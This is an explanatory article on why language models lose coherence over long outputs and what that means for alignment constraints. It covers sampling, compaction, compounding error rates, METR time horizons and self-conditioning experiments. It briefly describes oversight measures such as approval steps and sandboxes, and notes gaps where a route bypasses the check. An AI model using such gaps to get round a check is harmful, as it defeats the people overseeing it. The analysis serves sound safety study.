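# How language models lose coherence over long outputs, and what this means for alignment constraints

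## What coherence means and how a model produces a long output

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, in which a model repeatedly uses software tools and reads the results. A model's output is coherent when later parts agree with earlier parts, with the facts of the situation and with the goal. Models that do a short task well have often lost coherence when the same task grew longer. For example, a character in a story may change age halfway through, or an agent that manages stock may reorder goods that have already arrived. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, lists contradicting earlier statements among the known limits of the technology.

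Companies now let models work for hours with little supervision, so loss of coherence affects more than the quality of novels. One argument for restricting deployed models is that if nobody can count on a model to keep to its task and its rules through a long session, somebody should limit what it does alone. To judge that argument, we need to know how a model produces long output and which sense of "coherent" and "long" is meant, because people use each word in several ways.

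### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 of them. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

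Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The network scores looking up the order at 2.5, escalating the case at 1.35, asking a clarifying question at 1.0 and denying the request at −1.0. The probability of token *i* with score *z* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator can choose. At T = 1 the four probabilities come to 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A greedy decoder always takes the likeliest token, so it always looks up the order. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and in about 36 runs out of 100 it does something else. Halving the temperature raises the top probability to 0.869, while doubling it lowers the figure to 0.453. Most systems sample, because greedy decoding tends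 to produce dull and repetitive text.

This is the main reason why two runs of the same request differ. Once one token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts, and they can move further apart with every step. In a chat, the difference may only be in wording. Hydari and Iqbal describe a more serious case, in which an agent writes a database query. One run selects customers whose status is "active", another selects those whose status is "active" or "pending", and everything the agent does afterwards is based on a different list of people.

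Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation between runs. It normally makes the decoder pick the most probable token at each step, but providers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change how numbers are rounded. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is picked. Live websites and databases can also change between runs. A sampled run, however, will repeat exactly if the operator fixes the random seed, software, hardware and inputs. The randomness therefore comes from how the system is set up, not from the network itself.

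Appending matters as much as sampling in long outputs, because ordinary generation never goes back to erase a token. A model can write "correction: the meeting is on Tuesday", but the wrong day stays in the text it continues from.

### What the model has in front of it

Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its scores. They do not change while the model writes, so its information about the current job comes from its context, the text the software supplies plus whatever the model has added. The context window is the maximum size of that text, including the output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of one million tokens but can generate at most 128,000 in a single request.

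Many models also reason before they answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer in one or two tokens has to fit all its computation into one or two passes. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more passes. Developers now train models to do this by rewarding correct answers in fields such as mathematics and coding, as Barolo describes. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens that count towards the context window, so a one-line answer may come at the end of a very long output. With some older Claude models, Anthropic's software removes the reasoning from earlier turns to save space, which leaves the model's earlier conclusions in the context without the steps that led to them.

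### The agent loop and compaction

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a language model to take actions. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a tool call, such as a command to open a file, or a final message to the user. If it produces a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

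When the user replies, the software sends the model the whole history again with the new message at the end. This gives the model access to earlier turns, but it also makes the prompt longer each time, and a long session can fill the context window.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces older context with a summary so the session can continue. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes the summary, and a developer can choose to keep the latest turns word for word. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it does not intend people to read, so a supervisor cannot check what survived by reading it. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, compaction that is too aggressive can drop details whose importance shows only later. A dropped instruction stops influencing the model unless the software supplies it again.

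### Three kinds of long output, three kinds of coherence

Long output can be one long text, a long conversation or a long agent run. In one long text, such as a technical manual, nearly everything the model reads after the first few pages is its own writing. In a conversation, each reply may be only a paragraph, and a person's messages come in between. The person can correct mistakes but can also change their mind, and then the model has to work out which of two conflicting requests still holds. In an agent run, much of the new text comes from tools. This ties the work to outside facts that are hard to ignore, such as a failed software test. But the agent's actions also change files, orders and accounts, so an early mistake can change what the agent has to work with later.

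In one sense, a text is coherent when its later statements agree with its earlier ones. This is a weaker property than truth. If a model writes a guide to Australia that names Sydney as the capital, and every later chapter places the parliament and the embassies there, the guide is coherent but false.

A model's actions can also fail to cohere with its goal, and checking its sentences one by one will not reveal this. For example, a customer asks how to return a coat she bought forty days ago. The reply explains that the shop takes returns for thirty days, that refunds arrive within a week, that she can print a label at home and that a coat travels best folded in tissue paper. Every sentence is true, but the reply never tells her that she has missed the deadline, so she posts the coat and the shop sends it back. An agent can fail in the same way on a larger scale. Asked to repair a login page,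 it might spend an hour tidying the surrounding code, and do that well, without fixing the page.

The remaining sense is coherence between repeated runs, or how far a system's answers agree across many attempts at the same task. It is a property of a set of outputs rather than a single one. It differs from reliability, the probability that a system does a given task correctly each time it is asked. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in twenty runs out of twenty is perfectly consistent but has a reliability of zero on that question. Some researchers use "incoherence" only for the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts and not from a consistent mistake. That quantity is error-incoherence, and measuring it tells us little about whether a story contradicts itself.

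### Four measures of length

The word "long" causes at least as much confusion, because studies measure length in four ways and people often cite a result about one as if it applied to the others.

Output length is the number of tokens a model writes, and input length is the number it reads. *You don't need long context* (2026) further distinguishes the size of the material that comes with a task from the amount in the model's context at a given moment. An agent can search a vast archive one page at a time without ever having a long context, which at the time of that study meant roughly 256,000 tokens or more. Most research has focused on long inputs. In *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) objected that long outputs had received far less attention, even though novels and long-term plans depend on them.

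The number of dependent steps is the length of a chain in which each step starts from the result of the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of booking a flight: for each option the agent checks times, baggage rules and reviews, then applies discounts, then chooses. The paper distinguishes planning these steps from executing them. An agent can have a good plan and still make a mistake while executing it. The paper defines step accuracy as the probability that a model gets one step right, whatever happened before it, and horizon length as the first step at which the share of runs without any mistake falls below a threshold, usually one half. Dependent steps are the natural unit for measuring how small error rates compound over a chain.

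Human task time is how long a person would need to finish a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has made this the best-known measure. It times skilled people who try to finish a task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and averages the successful attempts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the human times are probably longer than a professional who does the job daily would need, since the people tested know less about it.

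In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that a time horizon of four hours means an AI can replace four hours of human labour with a 50% success rate, not that it can work alone for four hours. Models are usually much faster than people when they succeed. "Horizon" means a number of steps in Sinha and colleagues' work and a length of human working time in METR's, and there is no fixed way to convert one into the other.

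Some invented tasks show how far the four measures can come apart:

| Task | Input | Output | Dependent steps | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one clause in a 600-page contract | Very long | One sentence | Few | Hours |
| Write 500 unrelated product descriptions | Short | Very long | Few within each, none between them | Weeks |
| Keep a running total of 2,000 small numbers | Moderate | One number, if nobody asks for the working | 2,000 | An hour or two |
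| Repair an obscure software fault | Moderate | A few changed lines | Varies with the search | A day |

Finding the clause shows that a model can pick a fact out of a long input, but not whether it could keep the running total. The product descriptions would take a person the longest, but they hardly test coherence because an error in one doesn't affect the next.

### What counts as an alignment constraint

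An alignment constraint is a limit on what a model may do or decide alone. Developers can put one into the model's training, its instructions or the software around it. One example is a rule that an agent must ask before it deletes a customer's records.

To train the rule into a model, a developer can have people compare pairs of answers and choose the one in which the model asks before deleting. A second network learns to predict those choices, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers that this network scores highly. The rule is then stored in the weights, where compaction cannot remove it. However, this training only makes deletion without asking unlikely, not impossible.

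The developer can instead write the rule into the prompt. Codex gets some of its rules this way. According to Bolin, each session starts with a message that lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it should ask the user for permission. OpenAI's format gives this message more weight than the user's own messages, but it is still text in the context, and more text accumulates after it as the session continues.

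With an approval step, the model can still produce a deletion command, but a separate program holds it until a person agrees. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking actions before they run wherever customers, records, money or security are at stake. The check protects the record even if the model has completely lost track of the rule, as long as the person pays attention and every route to the database passes through the check. The last condition is easy to overlook. For instance, Codex's command sandbox covers only its built-in command-line tool, so tools from outside servers need their own safeguards.

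## How small error rates add up over many steps

An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls for one request can fail most of the time even if it gets nearly every call right. Suppose a task has t steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

P(success) = p^t

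To find the longest task that the agent completes at a success rate s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, the 50% horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is about 693 steps. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving p from 99% to 99.5% extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues used this point to argue against the idea that progress in AI is slowing down. The horizon is much shorter when the task requires high reliability. At p = 0.99, the 80% horizon is 22 steps and the 99% horizon is a single step.

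The formula holds only if every step has the same chance of error, regardless of what happened before it, and the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real agents can break both assumptions. If one error makes the next more likely, the success rate falls faster than p^t. If the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a 1% error rate has the same effect as a 0.1% error rate, and the horizon increases from 69 steps to 693.

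*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of how AI systems perform on a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles, builds in the second assumption by defining p^t as the chance of avoiding any irrecoverable mistake. It uses human solving time as a proxy for t. The paper treats the formula as a null model, a simple baseline to compare with data, and notes that these puzzles often depend on one correct insight rather than a long derivation without errors.

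### LeCun's argument against token-by-token models

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that models that write one token at a time could not be made reliable over long outputs without a major redesign. He reasoned that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

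The algebra is right, but critics dispute its assumptions. They argue that a model can correct a wrong token later, and a reader who gets the right answer at the end may not care about a false start. They also argue that errors are not independent or equally likely at every token. Many tokens only finish a word or a stock phrase, and most questions have a huge number of acceptable answers, so a different token is often not an error.

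LeCun's defenders can answer both replies by redefining e as the chance of an error that the model never repairs. This keeps the formula intact, but we can't tell from it how large e is or whether e stays the same as the text gets longer. If e is small enough, the exponential decline hardly matters at the lengths people use.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, to work through chains of 24 simple arithmetic steps, each starting from the previous result. In one experiment, 697 of 800 runs got all 24 steps right. In another experiment with chains of this kind, the model wrote about 144 tokens per step, or roughly 3,500 tokens per chain. If e had been one in a thousand, only about 3% of chains that long would have been correct. The actual success rate of 87% implies about one unrepaired error per 25,000 tokens.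 This is one narrow task, and a model can be much worse at others, but the result shows that generating text one token at a time does not by itself guarantee that an answer of several thousand tokens will go wrong.

So LeCun's argument gives a valid reason to expect success to fall as outputs get longer, but it does not establish a limit. How fast success falls has to be measured, and most of the debate about it uses data from METR.

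### How METR measures a time horizon

The dependent steps in a real software job are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. Its current suite of 228 tasks consists of 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a larger collection called HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. METR chose tasks that don't split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but counts a long debugging job, in which each fix exposes a new fault, as a long task.

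METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful human times, or to an estimate where it has no usable times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks rely on estimates. Both the human times and the estimates are quite noisy. According to a METR research note from March 2026, 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

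Each AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives a success rate of one half. The slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is called a log-logistic curve. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a shallower slope means a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

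*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Later in 2025, GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes.

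Going from 59 minutes to 12 hours takes about 3.6 doublings. The two models came out roughly a year apart, so the time horizon doubled every three or four months, though METR changed its task suite in between. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, also gives a doubling time of four months.

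### The 16-hour warning

The recent horizons are much less certain than the older ones because few tasks are left that are hard enough to test the newest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. In January it had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes more than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that long tasks are more likely than short ones to have human times that were guessed rather than measured. Opus 4.6, for example, has a point estimate of 12 hours, but Cotra gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

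METR's research note shows that time-horizon estimates are indirect enough to fall when a model's results improve. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes lowered its estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. The log-logistic curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a few occur, the best fit is a shallower curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public had an even larger effect, lowering the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

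The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another.

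Equal jumps on METR's chart also don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI directly from which models solved it, and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which each extra minute a task takes a human adds a fixed risk of failure.

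On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title also calls those capabilities harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

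### A half-life for agents

METR's horizons raise the question of why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour task by doing eight hours of work twice. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that this is because agents, like radioactive atoms, have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, stays the same. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

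This is p^t again, with human minutes in place of steps. In terms of the 50% horizon h,

P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

so h is the agent's half-life. The curve has only one adjustable number, and everything else follows from it. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

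The idea also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate in METR's original data, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively. Ord points out that horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor only if the hazard rate falls by that factor throughout the task. Progress would then mean halving the hazard rate every seven months, whatever shape the curve has.

Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's results about as well as the log-logistic one, and preferred it because it was simpler. He presented it as a rough regularity in one task suite and called for a formal comparison. He also noticed that the human results didn't fit. People succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half. Under constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, or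 the human data may mix strong and weak performers, an explanation that is important below.

Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, proposed that longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain one especially hard part, rather than because errors accumulate. In this model, the task gets a number of random draws proportional to its length, the AI gets a number proportional to its ability, and the AI succeeds if it has the highest draw. This gives exactly METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. In the 2025 data, the fitted slopes for AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, which is close enough to 1 to be suggestive, while the human slope was 0.56.

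If the hardest part of a task determines success, an agent succeeds one time in three at twice its 50% horizon, compared with one in four under constant hazard. An agent needs better checking if many small errors accumulate, but checking the easy parts achieves little if a single hard part decides the outcome. Hilton thought the truth probably combined both accounts, since constant hazard leaves out recovery from small errors and the hardest-part account leaves out failures on easier parts. Ord replied that he saw constant hazard as a first approximation and expected something to improve on it.

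### Ord's change of mind

Something did in early 2026. Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts last. It adds one number, the shape k, to the exponential:

P(success) = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

If k = 1, this is the half-life formula. If k is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has run without failing, the less likely it is to fail at the next step. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for recent leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

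In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. He was persuaded because k fell on the same side of 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that k had hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard across the whole task, and the AI and human curves still differed in shape.

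The shape matters in practice away from the 50% point. The figures below come from the formulas above, and the last column assumes a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | Success at half the 50% horizon | At twice the horizon | At ten times the horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 71% | 25% | 0.1% | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 63% | 35% | 6% | 37 seconds |
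| Weibull, k = 0.37 (human shape) | 58% | 41% | 20% | Half a second |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 2.3 minutes |

At twice the horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds 35% of the time instead of 25%. On very long tasks the difference is very large. But for the same 50% horizon, a low k also means more failures on short tasks.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

The table also shows why high-reliability horizons are so uncertain. Between half and twice the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and the log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 differ by about one percentage point, which is too little for any realistic amount of noisy data to separate them. Yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly four, and the constant-hazard curve's 99% horizon is more than four times the longer of the two.

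The gap was wider between the curves that Hamilton fitted. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord considered the Weibull curve slightly more plausible in advance, and concluded that these horizons are deeply uncertain. METR also found the two curves about equally good when it tested them on task families left out of the fit.

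Measuring the 99% horizon directly would settle the matter, but it is hard because it takes so many independent attempts. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 of them without a single failure, since 0.99^299 is about 0.05. Repeating the same few tasks won't provide these, because a second attempt at a task adds much less information than an attempt at a new one. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task were all passes or all failures, compared with the about 60% expected from METR's kind of fit.

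METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% figure. Such a figure would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are difficult to design and time. A few broken tasks could also badly distort the result, because an agent that fails one task in a hundred scores about the same as a perfect agent given one faulty task in a hundred.

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others. Even if it does, the timing is very uncertain because the horizon's level is unknown. Under constant hazard with a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With k = 0.6, the lag is about six years. A four-month doubling time would shorten these lags to about two years and three and a half years, respectively.

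### How mixed tasks can hide rising errors

METR compares tasks of different lengths and never observes the hazard inside a run. The tasks also differ in how hard they are per minute of human time, so a k below 1 doesn't show that agents become more dependable as they work.

Suppose half the tasks in a hypothetical suite are hard, with a 10% chance of failure at each step, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. At the first step, the average hazard is 5.5%. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the attempts at hard tasks are still running, compared with 60% of the attempts at easy ones. Nearly all the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, so the average hazard has fallen to 1.1%. It fell because most attempts at hard tasks failed early and dropped out of the average, not because any agent became more careful.

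The average hazard can also fall while errors become more frequent in every run. If the hazard rises by half over those 50 steps, from 10% to 15% on the hard tasks and from 1% to 1.5% on the easy ones, the average still falls from 5.5% to about 1.5%. If a test suite has the same mixture of hard and easy tasks at every length, its success curve has this misleading shape too. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

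Zhao proved that a mixture of tasks that each have constant hazard can produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. If tasks differ by a fixed multiplier on their hazard, the shape k from a Weibull fit across a suite gives only a lower bound on the shape within a task. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a within-task k of 0.6, 1 or 2, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not narrow the range.

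Repeated attempts at the same task show how much tasks differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% success rate that defines the horizon therefore depends on which task the model faces rather than on chance variation between attempts.

Zhao used such agreement to estimate how the hazard changes within tasks. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the hazard rises, succeeding twice is more likely. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no clear sign of falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In the older data, the results pointed to rising hazard for the five strongest models. The newer data gave weaker evidence of rising hazard,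 which disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

Researchers can avoid much of the mixing by generating one kind of task at many lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests nine models this way in more than 10,000 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, p^t described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden threshold did. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. The decline was steepest on a cipher task in which one misapplied edit spoils everything after it, as the no-recovery assumption would suggest. But the comparison did not include a curve with falling hazard, so it cannot rule one out.

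Even with generated tasks, final results don't show whether long tasks fail more often because errors pile up towards the end or because the length makes every part harder, including the beginning. To test this, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic chains in 24-step and 48-step versions that shared the same first 24 steps. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. With gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, success on the shared steps fell by about 31 percentage points.

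An eight-hour task may therefore be harder than two four-hour tasks done in a row, and a pass or fail at the end cannot show where a run first went wrong. Zhao suggests that benchmarks should generate tasks that begin the same way and record at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct.

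## Why errors become more frequent within a run

Checkpoints inside a run can show where an agent goes wrong, but not why its error rate rises as it works, because three possible causes grow together. The input gets longer, any mistakes the agent makes accumulate in it, and each new result depends on more earlier steps.

These causes call for different remedies. If the length of the context causes the errors, a shorter context would help. If old mistakes lead to new ones, correcting or deleting them would be enough. If the problem is the chain of steps itself, someone has to split the task up or hand part of it to ordinary software. Long runs would fail more often even if p, the chance of getting each step right, stayed the same, because p^t shrinks as the number of steps t grows, but this doesn't explain why p itself falls.

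Errors sometimes only appear to become more frequent, because an old error carries forward. If a bookkeeper writes down a wrong balance on Monday and adds correctly for the rest of the week, all five daily balances will be wrong because of one mistake. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, deliberately produced this effect with Qwen3-8B, which answered without reasoning first. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and numbered each reply. Around step 100, Serval raised the number in one past reply by ten. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still exactly ten too high about 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

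Errors that show up late may also have entered early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to their earliest fault. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it became visible was another 67% of the run. An experiment on rising error rates therefore has to separate new mistakes from the delayed effects of earlier ones.

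### From exposure bias to self-conditioning

In basic training, a language model predicts the next token from text that people wrote. In use, it predicts from its own output, so one mistake can put it in a position that training never covered, where it is more likely to make another. This mismatch between training and use is known as exposure bias. Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2015, as Sinha and colleagues recount. With this method, the model writes a whole output and then receives a reward, so it learns from texts that contain its own mistakes.

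In the exposure bias explanation, errors increase because the context is unlike the model's training data. Errors in the context could also lead to more errors because the model continues a familiar pattern. Training teaches a model to continue a text consistently with what came before, and the most plausible continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The tendency of a model to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context is called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this effect from the effects of length.

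### The running-sum experiment

The task is very simple. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure comes from execution.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without one.

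Step accuracy, which counts a correct update of a wrong total as correct, also fell as the turns went by, so inherited errors do not explain the rise in errors. The individual operations were not too hard either, since models made almost no errors when they only looked numbers up or only added pairs of numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when models received the numbers directly and just had to keep the total. The full task, which combines looking up with keeping the total, was clearly harder.

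To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies in the chat history with artificial ones in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. They kept the number of turns and the format the same, so any differences in accuracy had to come from the errors.

Even with a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so earlier mistakes don't explain all of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. This is the best evidence that errors cause more errors, because the experimenters controlled how many errors the history contained. In ordinary runs, a harder problem may cause both the earlier and the later mistakes.

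Increasing model size removed only part of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps when the context contains worked examples but hurts when it contains a series of mistakes.

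Keeping only the most recent turns in the history helped more, and the fewer turns the software kept, the more accuracy improved. This works because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their previous total at every turn gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma models early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner.

The researchers also looked for the pattern in failed agent runs that others had annotated. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). This is weaker evidence than the edited histories, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be copying its earlier actions or may be unable to generate a better one.

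### How far reasoning helps

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, which may make them less likely to continue the pattern of the preceding text. Second, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn, and the reasoning that the researchers read did not refer back to earlier answers. Gemma 3 models that were only told to think step by step still self-conditioned.

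A separate test in the paper measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. These figures are from 2025, and the models have since been superseded. They show how much reasoning extends a chain of steps, but they don't measure immunity to earlier wrong answers, because a single turn has no earlier answers in it.

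Reasoning models are not fully immune to errors in their context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on hard problems that came with one or two wrong solutions, which the models were told to check before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and gpt-oss-20b's from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems, from 88.8% to 88.1%, but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on problems from the 2025 competition. Gemini 3 Pro also lost little accuracy.

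Earlier wrong answers badly affected the Qwen3 family in Cheng and colleagues' tests but not in the running-sum task. The most likely reason is that a reasoning model can ignore its past replies when keeping a running sum, but has to read the wrong solution closely in Cheng and colleagues' tests to judge it. Its next attempt then tends to have a similar structure. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

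The wrong solutions usually came from other models, so most of these results concern errors in the context generally, not a model's own errors specifically. But Cheng and colleagues also had gpt-oss-20b revise its own answers over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent attempts rose with the number of attempts.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in the chat history of commercial models, then asked the same question again. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37%. Much of the harm in such tests comes from copying. When seven small models answered multiple-choice questions after ten planted mistakes, between 75% and 99% of their wrong answers repeated the planted one, even though the researchers had picked it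 at random.

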